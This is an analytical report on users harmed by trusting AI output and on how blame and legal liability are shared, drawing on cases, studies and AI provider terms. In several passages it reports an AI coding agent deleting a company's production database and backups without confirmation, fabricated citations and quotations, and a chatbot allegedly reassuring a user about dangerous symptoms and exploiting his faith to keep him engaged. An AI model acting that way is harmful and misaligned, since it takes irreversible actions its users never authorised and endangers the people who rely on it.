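If the man asked about his diet and ChatGPT recommended bromide, he is a clear example of a harmed user. If he asked a general chemistry question, the answer may have been accurate, and he needed a warning or a question about his purpose. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms of service, which state that its products are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition and that users should not treat the output as a sole source.

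### Damages and refunds

Air Canada's loss was far smaller, but a tribunal imposed it. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the real policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for a partial refund on 17 November. The following February an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay.

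In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another.

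Both parties were harmed users. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's wrong answer and paid too much, which was a direct loss. The tribunal then shifted most of that loss to Air Canada, the deployer, as an imposed loss. The missing safeguard was a check that the chatbot's answers matched the airline's own policy page. The chatbot may not have been the kind of AI behind the fake court cases, however. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how it worked, and the conversation took place nearly three weeks before ChatGPT was released, so the wrong answer may have come from a script that a person wrote.

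The consulting firm Deloitte paid back far more, for a more familiar kind of error. Australia's employment department had hired it for about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Paoli (2025) reports that the review cited nonexistent academic papers and contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment, and describes the errors as allegedly AI-generated. According to CFO Dive, Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000, about 22 per cent of the contract's value, and a corrected version appeared in October 2025. A department spokesperson said the substance of the review had not changed.

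Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department in a letter and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The firm evidently had such processes but didn't use them. It didn't mention AI in the letter or explain what staff had asked an AI system to do. Deloitte kept more than three-quarters of the fee.

### Lost posts

Benj Edwards, the senior AI reporter at the technology site Ars Technica, lost his job in February 2026 over fabricated quotations in one article. As Harrison Dupré describes in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, Edwards was working from bed with a fever on a story about the engineer Scott Shambaugh. He asked an experimental AI tool to extract Shambaugh's exact words from the source material. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT why, and ended up with paraphrases that he mistook for quotations.

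The article appeared on 13 February, and Shambaugh objected that he had never said these things. Two days later, Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) retracted the article and acknowledged a breach of the site's written policy. Edwards took full responsibility and said his co-author had played no part in the error. By the end of the month, Edwards's staff page described him in the past tense.

Edwards chose the tools, relied on the result and lost his job, so he meets all three conditions for a harmed user. The missing safeguard was comparing each quotation with its source, which would have taken minutes. He knew the risk better than most people because he wrote about AI for a living. The retraction corrected the record about Shambaugh.

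Craig Guildford, the chief constable of West Midlands Police in England, is a less clear example. In October 2025 his force advised that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match in Birmingham. The force then gave the local safety group a written case for the ban, which mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that had never taken place. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, traces the error to a search with Microsoft's Copilot, based on what an interviewee told him. Nobody had properly validated all the material in the document, and the officer responsible for intelligence had not helped to prepare it.

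Guildford had told the inspectors that the force did not use AI for the document, and told a parliamentary committee on 6 January 2026, "We do not use AI". Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that he then wrote to the committee that he had only recently learned of Copilot's role. He retired on 16 January. LBC reports that retiring entitled him to a full pension after 32 years' service, although many people had wanted him sacked.

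Correct output probably would not have saved Guildford. The West Ham match was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke lists, and several of the others exaggerated what Maccabi's supporters had done in Amsterdam. Cooke also found confirmation bias in the force's case. The safety group had settled on the ban on 16 October, eight days before it received the document with the invented match, though it planned to use that document to reconsider the decision. Guildford's denials also became part of the scandal, as happened with several of the lawyers.

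Guildford did not run the search either. The IOPC (2026), England's police watchdog, announced in August that it was investigating him for possibly failing to make sure that others had checked the document. It was separately investigating a staff member who allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. These investigations may not lead to disciplinary proceedings. Guildford resembles LoDuca, who signed a document without knowing how his colleague had researched it. The force fits the definition of a harmed user better, because one of its staff chose Copilot and the force relied on the result.

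### How the errors came to light

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. A missing database is hard to miss because the software that depends on it stops working. Deloitte's false references disrupted nothing, and the department learned of them because a welfare academic noticed them and told a journalist. The journalist's questions led the deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, to demand that Deloitte explain them by the end of the day.

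How soon people notice a false statement depends largely on who reads it. Shambaugh knew immediately that the quotations were wrong, but a nonexistent academic paper has no author to complain. Moffatt discovered the chatbot's error when he tried to claim the money. Human errors can also go unnoticed. If the fares and taxes that Rivers lists are correct, two mistakes in his addition left Moffatt C$20 short.

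Direct losses are not always obvious, though. The man who ate bromide had acne, fatigue and insomnia before he went to hospital, and evidently didn't connect them with his new salt. He initially told the doctors that he took no medicines or supplements. The standard blood test also registered the bromide as chloride, so the doctors needed further tests and advice from poison specialists to find the cause. He told them about ChatGPT only once he was improving.

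Discovering a loss quickly also does not mean the user could have prevented it. Crane knew about the deletion almost at once, but only a delay or a request for confirmation would have let him check the command before it ran. Deloitte's staff could have looked up every reference before submitting the report, but nothing alerted them to the need. Verification is therefore more useful against false text than against an agent's actions, unless the agent has to stop before it acts.

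A loss imposed by others depends on somebody catching the error. Deloitte would probably have kept its whole fee if the academic had not read its report closely. But Crane would have lost his database even if nobody else had noticed.

### What incident records leave out

Public databases of AI incidents misrepresent who gets hurt because discovery is so uneven. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters a harm must pass through to enter a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause and record it. The record has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit the database's definition.

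The effects of these filters multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that one kind of harm has an 80 per cent chance of passing each filter and another has a 50 per cent chance. About 26 per cent of the first kind would reach the database, but less than 2 per cent of the second. If the two were equally common, the first would appear in the records about seventeen times as often.

The harms most likely to pass the filters are sudden, dramatic and plainly due to AI, with an English-speaking victim who comes forward. Crane's case fits this description almost perfectly. The bromide case might have failed at the second filter if the patient had not mentioned ChatGPT. A company that finds an invented figure in its own work and quietly corrects it has good reason not to report it, and so does an employee who fears for their job.

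Losses imposed by an institution are sometimes better documented because the institution publishes its reasons, as the tribunal did in *Moffatt*. Employers usually don't publish their reasons for dismissing someone. Even after a very public retraction, Ars Technica would say only that it does not comment on personnel decisions.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI increases the number of reports to the AI Incident Database, but individual failures get less media coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that under-reporting is probably the much stronger effect. A fall in recorded incidents would therefore be poor evidence that fewer users were losing data or money.

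Studies of these databases differ on whether users are the main victims. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) read reports of 499 incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video, and found that most harmed people other than the end user. They contrast this with an earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues, which used language models to classify 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds and found that the vast majority harmed the person interacting with the system.

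The difference may be partly real, since generative AI makes it easy to harm strangers, and Li and colleagues found that malicious use was common. Fraudsters who make fake videos count as end users, so including their cases lowers the share of incidents that harm the user. Some of the harms are also hypothetical, because Li and colleagues assumed the worst where a report left the outcome unclear, as when a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down.

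There appears to be no published count of how often an incident database lists the deployer as the harmed party. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) comes fairly close. It sorts 962 entries in the AI Incident Database by who was harmed, using eight overlapping groups that include users, employees and organisations, but none for deployers. Edwards could count as a user or an employee, and Air Canada as an organisation, but the same groups could also include employees and organisations harmed by somebody else's AI system.

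Someone could make a rough count from the database, which lists the deployers and harmed parties in each incident, as in its entry for *Mata*. But the count would be hard to interpret. The database defines a deployer as whoever is responsible for the system once it is in use, and when a private person uses ChatGPT, that could be either the person or OpenAI. For a similar reason, Allmendinger and colleagues avoided the database's labels and worked out each party's role from the news articles.

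The OECD's incident monitor could not be used to count, even roughly, the victims who were also the AI's users, because it records the type of victim but not their role. OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026) lists the affected parties as "Workers" and "Other". OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists "Business" and "Consumers". It also reports "significant data loss" but does not mention that Railway recovered the data.

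## Blame when the person at fault is also the person hurt

After PocketOS lost its database, Jer Crane blamed the companies whose products had failed, and many people on X blamed Crane. If the agent had wiped a stranger's data, Crane would clearly have owed the stranger something. Instead, much of the loss fell on his own company. That doesn't settle whether he was to blame or how much of the loss he should bear, because a user can cause a loss without being at fault, and even a user who is at fault may not deserve to bear all of it.

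### Cause, blame and desert

A person is a cause of a loss if it would not have happened without something they did. Every harmed user meets this test because they chose the system and relied on it, but the provider meets it too. Jake Moffatt helped cause the overpayment to Air Canada just by buying the tickets.

Blame also requires a failing. Moffatt trusted an airline's statement about its own fares, and the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have checked it. Steven Schwartz cited cases to a court without looking them up, which lawyers had treated as a failing long before chatbots existed.

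Whether someone deserves a loss also depends on how large it is. Suppose Railway had never recovered the data that PocketOS lost. Crane's mistakes would have been the same, but the damage could have ended his company. He can't have deserved both outcomes. Philosophers call this problem moral luck, because how badly a mistake turns out often depends on things outside the person's control.

A judge can at least try to match a fine to the lawyer's fault, whereas the size of a direct loss depends on what the accident happens to cause. It is therefore easier to argue that a user deserves an imposed loss than a direct one, if the institution imposing it sets the amount carefully.

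### The argument for leaving the loss with the user

The argument runs as follows:

1. The user had a duty to check the output.
2. The user could have checked it.
3. The user knew, or should have known, that it might be wrong.
4. So the loss is fairly theirs.

LLRX's *It's Not the AI. It's the Lawyer*, an essay on legal ethics, argues that a lawyer who files an unread brief is no more a victim of hallucination than a doctor who countersigns an unread lab result is a victim of laboratory error. Each "possessed the means to verify, and chose not to". The essay compares blaming the AI to saying that a paralegal wrote the document, an excuse the profession doesn't generally accept either.

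The duty to check looks doubtful if the provider has suggested that checking is unnecessary. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and Crane paid for the product partly to avoid supervising every step. Even LLRX, which is harsh on careless lawyers, complains that vendors aggressively sell legal AI tools to firms whose leaders can't judge them. Buyers who trust a company's promise of reliability have been misled, and it seems unfair for the company to then cite their duty to doubt it.

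The main reply is that professionals cannot delegate their duty. Gan explains in *The AI Accountability Reckoning* that the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024 requires lawyers to verify AI output appropriately, and warns that relying on it uncritically may breach their duty of competence. In *Ayinde*, the leading English case, the High Court held that responsibility for fake authorities rests entirely with the lawyer, whatever tool produced them. The lawyer owes this duty to the court and the client, neither of whom accepted the vendor's marketing claims, so the vendor can't release the lawyer from it.

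I think this reply succeeds, but it proves less than it seems to.

A professional duty to check explains why a misled lawyer still answers to the court, but it doesn't explain why the vendor should pay nothing towards the lawyer's loss. It also doesn't apply to people outside the professions. The man who ate bromide owed nobody a duty to check ChatGPT's chemistry. At most he was imprudent, and philosophers disagree about whether people can wrong themselves by being careless with their own health.

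Whether the user could have checked depends on time and access. An employer may demand more work than anyone can verify, and a lawyer may have no subscription to a full legal database. For lawyers, these excuses are again fairly weak. Gan notes that the Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, reminds them that they can still use the libraries of the Inns of Court, their professional societies. Anyone can look up a citation on a free website, and a lawyer who has no time to read a case can leave it out.

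Blame is harder to assign when an employer is involved. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case of July 2025, the judge sanctioned three lawyers at the large firm Butler Snow for filing fabricated authorities. Gan explains that the firm was not sanctioned because it had an AI committee and verification rules that the lawyers had broken. That seems fair if the firm also gave its lawyers time to follow the rules. If it didn't, its written policy would have protected it from blame for pressure it had created and left the lawyers responsible.

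A user who can't check an AI's output can always decline to use it, but some people lose much more than others by declining. A large firm can go back to its database, while a self-represented litigant may have no other legal help than a chatbot.

Agents raise a different problem because the user may expect to check their work but never get the chance. *Assistant or Actor?*, a study of students using a general-purpose agent, describes a pattern it calls "delegation regret".

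In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), participants generally rated the agent's work as successful but were uneasy that it had acted without their authorisation, especially when it sent an email. One participant had initiated the sending but still expected the agent to pause before that irreversible step. If that expectation is reasonable, a user who doesn't inspect a command before it runs may be trusting the product's design rather than neglecting a duty.

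Fluent output makes it harder to say that users should have known it was wrong. A language model produces invented citations in the same format as real ones, so nothing on the page distinguishes them. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, gave 342 Chinese undergraduates 24 reasoning problems, some with ChatGPT's help and some without. Students with unrestricted access to ChatGPT were more confident than those working alone, at 76 against 68 on a 100-point scale. They were also more accurate, by nearly seven percentage points, so the extra confidence had some basis. But ChatGPT's final recommendation was wrong about a third of the time, and these students accepted 62 per cent of the wrong recommendations. Ren didn't vary how fluent the answers were, so the experiment can't show that students accepted them because they were fluent.

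A defender of the argument can reply that users only need to know that the system makes errors, not recognise a particular one, and a lawyer in 2026 has had more than three years of news about fake citations. Under Formal Opinion 512, lawyers are also expected to understand the limits of the tools they use. Schwartz had a better excuse in early 2023 than any lawyer has now, although he too had a warning at the foot of the page. The reply is weaker for a private user with a general question, who may know that chatbots make mistakes but have no idea that this answer could be dangerous.

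Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if people should bear the losses their own carelessness causes. But several parties can be careless at once, and Crane's carelessness with the token doesn't cancel Railway's failure to delay the deletion. One answer is that clients pay professionals partly to take responsibility for the result, so a professional accepts the risk along with the fee. That justifies Deloitte's refund reasonably well, but it doesn't apply to Moffatt or the bromide patient, who were not selling anything.

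The argument therefore justifies most of the sanctions on lawyers, who have a clear duty and could easily have checked the AI's output. It gives much weaker support for leaving private users to bear all of a direct loss.

### Does the moral crumple zone fit?

Madeleine Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone gives a general reason to distrust blame placed on the user. In an automated system, a human operator can absorb the blame for a wider failure and so protect the system and the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

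*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a study of responsibility in military teams that include AI, describes two ways operators end up taking the blame. Some understand what is happening but feel like cogs in a machine, with no real power over it. Others don't have enough information to understand the situation. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) explains that observers blame them anyway because the operator's failure to step in is the most visible part of the accident. It also describes the "liability sink", in which the nearest human bears the legal liability too. Because of this worry, one study it cites advised health services to use only AI tools that present information, and to avoid those that recommend a treatment, until the law on defective products changes.

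Even with his limited research subscription, Schwartz had far more control than a pilot who suddenly takes over a failing aircraft. The pilot has seconds to act, incomplete information and no way to hand the controls back, while a lawyer with a legal database has days or weeks, knows exactly what to look up, and can delete a doubtful citation.

Part of the crumple zone idea still applies to *Mata*. Castel had to decide whether the lawyers had broken a rule, and OpenAI was not a party to the case, so blame fell on the nearest humans, as Elish's account would predict. But a crumple zone is unjust because the operator lacks control, which was not true of the lawyers.

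Crane is a harder case. During the nine seconds of the deletion he had no more control than the pilot, and probably less, since he didn't know it was happening. But he had control beforehand, when he chose where to keep the token and whether to make a separate backup. An employee ordered to use an AI tool is a better fit, especially if the company also sets a pace that leaves no time for checking.

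### How people divide blame between the user and the AI

Experiments can show whether ordinary people also care about control. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked 50 people in Britain and the United States to read a story in which a user tells an AI system to make money and the system does it by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the user's blame and the AI's blame on separate scales from 0 to 100. On average, they gave the user 45 and the AI 78.

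A second experiment, with about 160 new participants, varied how much the user had decided. Blame depended on who had chosen the means. When the user told the system to make money by hacking bank accounts, blame shifted back to the user, at 87 against 47 for the AI. When the user set only the goal, the ratings were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI, and they barely changed when the AI chose the goal as well (49 and 73).

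The user who specified the means had ordered a crime, so some of the 87 points must reflect criminal intention rather than control alone. Harmed users don't intend the damage, so a user who gives an agent detailed but innocent instructions would probably be blamed less.

Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a human carried out the hacking. Participants now gave the human 87 and the AI 57. This version is in one way closer to chatbot use, where the system produces text and a person files the brief or eats the bromide. The original story is closer to PocketOS, where the agent itself ran the command. People may therefore blame chatbot users more readily than agent users, even when both trusted the system equally.

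Another experiment added the company that developed the AI (the provider) to the story. In the version where the user set only the goal, the company had skipped security tests that could have predicted the failure. Participants blamed the user significantly less than when the story left the company out, even though the user had now also left the system unsupervised. Their blame ratings for the AI hardly changed. This suggests that people blame a user more when nobody mentions the provider, as is usual in a sanctions hearing, where the judge examines the lawyer's conduct.

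A larger survey found a mild tendency to rank users as most responsible. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 815 American adults a series of short scenarios and asked them to rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself from most responsible (1) to least responsible (3). Before participants read any of the study's articles, the average rank was about 1.8 for users, 2.0 for developers and 2.2 for the AI. In one scenario, a student copies a wrong answer from an AI system into their maths homework, so the user is the only person hurt. The published averages combine this scenario with very different ones, including a deliberate misinformation campaign, so they don't show how people judged the student.

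Hou and colleagues mainly tested whether humanlike descriptions of AI change people's views, and found little or no effect on whom people held responsible. LLRX complains that the word "hallucination" excuses lawyers. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that vocabulary makes much difference, although it compared whole articles and did not test that word on its own.

### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

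An AI system can't pay damages or lose a licence, so if people blame it, someone else may have to bear its share. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented accidents. In one, a restaurant owner who shares a server with a shop owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website, and the system deletes the shop's data to free up space.

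The jurors divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its "deployer", which here means the provider, the company that developed the system and made it available. Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

About 36 per cent of jurors assigned some fault to the AI in at least one of their two cases. They did so more often when the provider had contributed to the harm. Jurors assigned the AI some fault in 37 per cent of judgments in the deleted-data case, compared with under 10 per cent in a case where its advice had been safe.

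The paper calls it "blame leakage" when the AI's share moves to the victim or user instead of the provider. Three jurors who began with the same division of fault show how this works:

| | Victim | Provider | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another juror afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Another juror afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

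The juror who raised the provider's share to 55 per cent moved all of the AI's blame to the provider. The juror who chose 47 per cent divided the AI's blame among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares. The juror who chose 30 per cent moved the AI's blame, and some of the provider's, onto the victim and the user.

If the provider ought to absorb everything, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments that had given the AI some fault (73 per cent). It went to the victim alone in 23 of these, to the user alone in 31, and to both in 17. If it is acceptable for the original shares to grow in proportion, blame leaked in only 26 of 95 judgments (27 per cent). The higher figure depends on a moral assumption that Nguyen and colleagues discuss but don't fully endorse. The lower figure is better evidence that jurors were actively shifting blame, because rescaling the original shares can't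 produce it.

In both this study and Carro and Lagnado's, the user and the victim are different people. A harmed user is both, so blame shifted towards either the user or the victim might fall on the same person. The juror who ended up assigning 25 per cent of the blame to the victim and 45 per cent to the user had raised their combined share from 45 to 70 per cent, although no fact about the accident had changed. Real jurors might not add the shares when one person is both user and victim, but the example shows why harmed users could be especially exposed to shifts in blame.

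The jurors also blamed victims heavily. In the case with the safe AI advice, a man with a kidney condition receives an AI diet plan from a friend, who adds a suggestion to fast. The man ignores the plan's warning to see a doctor, and the fasting puts him in hospital. With the AI left out of the calculation, jurors gave him 64 per cent of the fault on average. The shop owner, who had ignored two emails recommending backups, received 41 per cent. Both resemble users who went ahead despite a warning, though neither had used the AI system himself.

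The study partly supports the argument from duty and ability. It uses a theory of blame from the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, which holds that when someone causes harm unintentionally, people ask whether that person was obliged to prevent it and able to do so. In 84 per cent of comparisons, jurors gave at least as much fault to the party who met more of these conditions. But when two parties met the same conditions, jurors gave them shares within ten percentage points of each other only 37 per cent of the time. People may be able to judge who is more to blame from each party's duty and ability to check, but not how much of the loss that party should carry.

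### How users judge themselves

There is less evidence on how people judge an error that hurt them. *Following wrong suggestions* (Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri, 2019) combined the roles of user and victim. Participants imagined going to a shop to buy a particular phone, accepting a recommendation for a different one, and later finding that their first choice would have suited them better. The recommendation came from a shop clerk for some participants and from a website run by an algorithm for others.

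Participants rated their self-blame at 6.6 out of 10 after the computer's advice and 8.4 after the clerk's. When they imagined the same choice a year later, the scores were 6.4 and 8.1. Only the later difference was statistically significant, and there was no clear difference in regret, guilt or disappointment. The sample was also very small, since the analysis kept only 38 of the 85 people recruited, and the paper's count of 15 women and 36 men adds up to 51 instead. The experiment is weak evidence that a computer's advice reduces self-blame, and participants still blamed themselves a good deal after it.

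Ren's results with a real chatbot support the same conclusion. After learning whether each answer was right, students rated how much the result was due to their own ability and effort, ChatGPT's advice, or the difficulty of the task. Those with unrestricted access tended to take credit for correct answers and blame outside causes for wrong ones. They averaged 0.42 on an index of this bias, compared with 0.21 for students who had to write down their own reasons and what would make them reject ChatGPT's advice before settling on an answer. The students with unrestricted access also tended to underestimate how much they had relied on ChatGPT, so some of them may have honestly misjudged their own part in the errors.

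Psychologists call this pattern self-serving bias. *Users taking the blame?*, a study of failures by service robots, cites earlier findings that the bias extends to technology, which people readily blame when it doesn't meet their needs. But the students in Ren's experiment lost only a correct answer. A person who has lost a job or a business may judge themselves more harshly, or have a stronger motive to blame somebody else.

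Observers don't seem to share this leniency towards people who follow an AI's advice. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that when a decision-maker had followed advice to act generously, observers shifted less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one, with average scores of 35 and 37.5. The difference is small, and the study was about selfishness rather than mistakes. Still, users and observers may disagree about how much an AI's bad advice excuses the person who took it.

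Public statements are a poor guide to what harmed users think. Benj Edwards took full responsibility for the false quotations in his article and may well have meant it. But a lawyer who says the same to a judge is also hoping for a lighter penalty, and a founder who blames a supplier may be hoping for help or compensation.

### The same error in two worlds

Suppose a freelance developer keeps her own business records and a client's records on one server. She approves an agent's clean-up command without reading it. Chance alone determines whether the command deletes her records or the client's, and the damage is $10,000 either way.

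She was equally careless in both worlds and took the same risk with the client's property. If blame depends on what she did and could have foreseen, she is equally to blame in both. The client has a complaint against her only in the world where the client lost something, but that difference comes from what happened afterwards.

If the server had never held anyone else's records, she would have risked only her own property, which people are usually free to do. Others could call her foolish, but it is hard to see whom she would have wronged. So her blame depends on whose interests she put at risk rather than on who ended up being harmed.

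Sympathy depends more than blame does on who actually suffers the loss. Most people would feel sorry for the developer if her own records vanished, and for the client if the client's did. They could feel sorry for the developer and still blame her. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), people who read about an AI system treating its user badly often faulted the user too. Some pitied the user while also thinking them negligent or stupid.

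Neither Carro and Lagnado nor Nguyen and colleagues varied who bore the loss while keeping the error the same, so their results can't show whether people would assign the same blame in each case. Moral luck suggests that many would judge the developer more harshly if the client suffered.

The two cases differ most in the remedy. Suppose a fair division makes the developer responsible for $7,000 of the loss and the agent's provider for $3,000. If the lost records were the client's, the client has a reason to pursue both of them. If they were the developer's own, she has already borne her $7,000 share. She also bears the provider's $3,000 unless she can make the provider pay it, and her own carelessness makes it easy for everyone, including her, to overlook that part of the loss.

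## Who pays in law

The freelance developer would currently find it hard to make the agent's provider pay its $3,000 share of her loss. No court appears to have issued a final judgment against a provider for a user's loss from trusting a wrong answer. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) notes that American courts have no settled rules on product liability for failures in AI legal research. A user has to fit the loss into an older type of claim and overcome the terms of the provider's contract, and may then have any award reduced for their own carelessness.

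### What the user has to prove

Nobody can sue an AI system. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that the law treats it as property, which has no duties and therefore no liability. A user who sues must trace the error to a failing by some person or company. They propose that courts use the system's observable features, including the safeguards its makers built in, as evidence of such failings. Under this approach, a court in the PocketOS case would ask why the agent could delete a volume without confirmation and why Crane had left a powerful token within its reach.

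American users have four main kinds of claim:

- Breach of contract, if the provider broke a promise to the user.
- Misrepresentation, if the provider made a false statement about the system and the user reasonably relied on it. State consumer protection laws allow similar claims.
- Negligence, if the provider owed the user a duty of care and its carelessness caused the loss.
- Strict product liability, if a defect in the product's design or warnings caused the loss, even if the provider was careful.

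It is unclear whether a chatbot's answer counts as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had misidentified using an encyclopedia. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher because product liability law covers a book as an object, not the ideas in it. The man who ate bromide would face the same objection if he sued OpenAI. He could answer that OpenAI designed the system that composed the advice, whereas the publisher only printed what an author wrote. The law professor Robin Feldman, quoted in Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026), describes the core question as whether AI models are more like libraries or "active advisors". Restrepo and colleagues see some movement towards treating software design as a product. In *Nazario v. ByteDance*, a New York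 trial court refused to dismiss product liability and negligence claims about a company's algorithms.

Another obstacle is the economic loss rule, which generally requires a physical injury or damage to other property before people can recover financial losses in negligence or product liability. The bromide patient would meet this condition, but a lawyer who was fined or a reporter who lost their job would not. Deleted data is a borderline case because courts disagree about whether it counts as property. An exception covers businesses that carelessly supply false information to guide other people's decisions, and it could apply more readily to a legal research vendor than to a general chatbot. The usual justification for the rule is that people who deal with each other commercially can divide financial risks by contract, which AI providers have already done in their own favour.

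### What users agree to

OpenAI's terms for consumers outside Europe make any use of outputs "at your sole risk", according to a copy kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents. OpenAI's *Business terms* make customers "solely responsible" for their use of outputs and for evaluating accuracy. Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for independently confirming outputs before relying on them.

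OpenAI also excludes damages for lost profits and lost data. According to another ConductAtlas record, it caps its total liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the past twelve months. A person who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240.

These limits apply only as far as the law permits. California, for example, does not let a company use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. A user therefore has good reason to allege that the provider knew its claims were false, since a user who proves only carelessness might recover just $240.

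A user who accepts the "sole risk" clause has, on paper, assumed the risk, which can defeat a claim even if the provider was careless. Without such a clause, the provider would have to show that the user knew about the danger and chose to accept it. Schwartz thought that ChatGPT could not invent cases, so he hardly accepted that risk knowingly. His mistake would count as carelessness, which in most American states reduces compensation and eliminates it only if the carelessness is serious enough.

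Providers do accept some risks from their output. Under its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, OpenAI covers API customers against claims that output infringes intellectual property, with exceptions such as infringement the customer should have known about. So a customer that publishes an AI-written report may be protected if the text copies a real paper, but the business terms make the customer responsible for checking whether the papers cited exist.

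### Dividing a $100,000 loss

Suppose a user gets past these obstacles and proves a loss of $100,000. A juror assigns 40 per cent of the fault to the user, 40 per cent to the provider and 20 per cent to the AI. Somebody else has to bear the AI's 20 per cent. The mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' study often shifted such a share to the victim or the user.

Most American states use comparative fault, which reduces compensation by the injured person's share of the fault. Pure comparative fault, the rule in California and New York, has no cut-off. Modified versions deny all compensation to a person whose share reaches half, or in other states exceeds half. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which almost any fault on the injured person's side defeats the claim. The user would recover these amounts:

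| Rule | Provider takes the AI's share | Both split it equally | User takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | $60,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| No recovery above half the fault | $60,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| No recovery at half or more | $60,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under pure comparative fault, the decision about the AI's share of fault changes the user's recovery by at most $20,000. Under either modified rule, it can change the recovery by $60,000, because it can put the user's share past the cut-off for recovering anything. If a court enforced OpenAI's cap against a $20-a-month subscriber, every recovery above zero would become $240.

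AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that other people were at fault. The law makes it harder to assign 20 per cent of the fault to the AI, but does not settle whether the user or the provider bears that share.

### Users who have sued

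The owner of a Californian bridal design business sued OpenAI on 7 July 2026 in *Craddock v. OpenAI*. She had bought a premium ChatGPT subscription for business strategy and drafting. According to Daily Journal, she alleges that ChatGPT wrote confidentiality agreements that she sent to manufacturers, and that these agreements were incomplete and inconsistent and left her intellectual property exposed. Her claims include failure to warn, negligent misrepresentation and intentional misrepresentation.

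She also claims breach of a contract that ChatGPT appeared to sign. One night in July 2025 she questioned its truthfulness from midnight until 5 a.m., then asked it to sign a promise to tell the truth and keep her information confidential. It produced what it described as a binding electronic signature. Her questions may hurt her case, because someone who doubts a chatbot for five hours will struggle to show that she reasonably trusted its promise to be honest. Her losses are also mainly financial, so the economic loss rule may apply.

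Scott Winters, a pastor, has a serious physical injury. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT-4o diagnosed him with a nervous system disorder and advised him to stay in a recliner and limit his movement. In July 2025 he told it that his groin was tender, and it assured him that this was "not something dangerous". Hours later, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. His doctors thought his immobility had probably caused them.

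OpenAI could argue that Winters shared the fault. He acknowledges in his complaint that ChatGPT advised him to see a professional in October 2024 and that relatives urged him to get medical care. He alleges that such disclaimers became rarer as the conversations grew longer, and that ChatGPT used his religious faith to keep him engaged. If a California court applied the state's own rule, sharing the fault would reduce his compensation but not eliminate it.

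Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), another suit by an individual, combines strict liability and negligence claims over ChatGPT's design and warnings. Robin Feldman says the outcome of such cases will depend partly on whether the user misused the product and whether general warnings that AI makes mistakes are enough. Courts will also weigh the alleged defect against the effect of fixing it.

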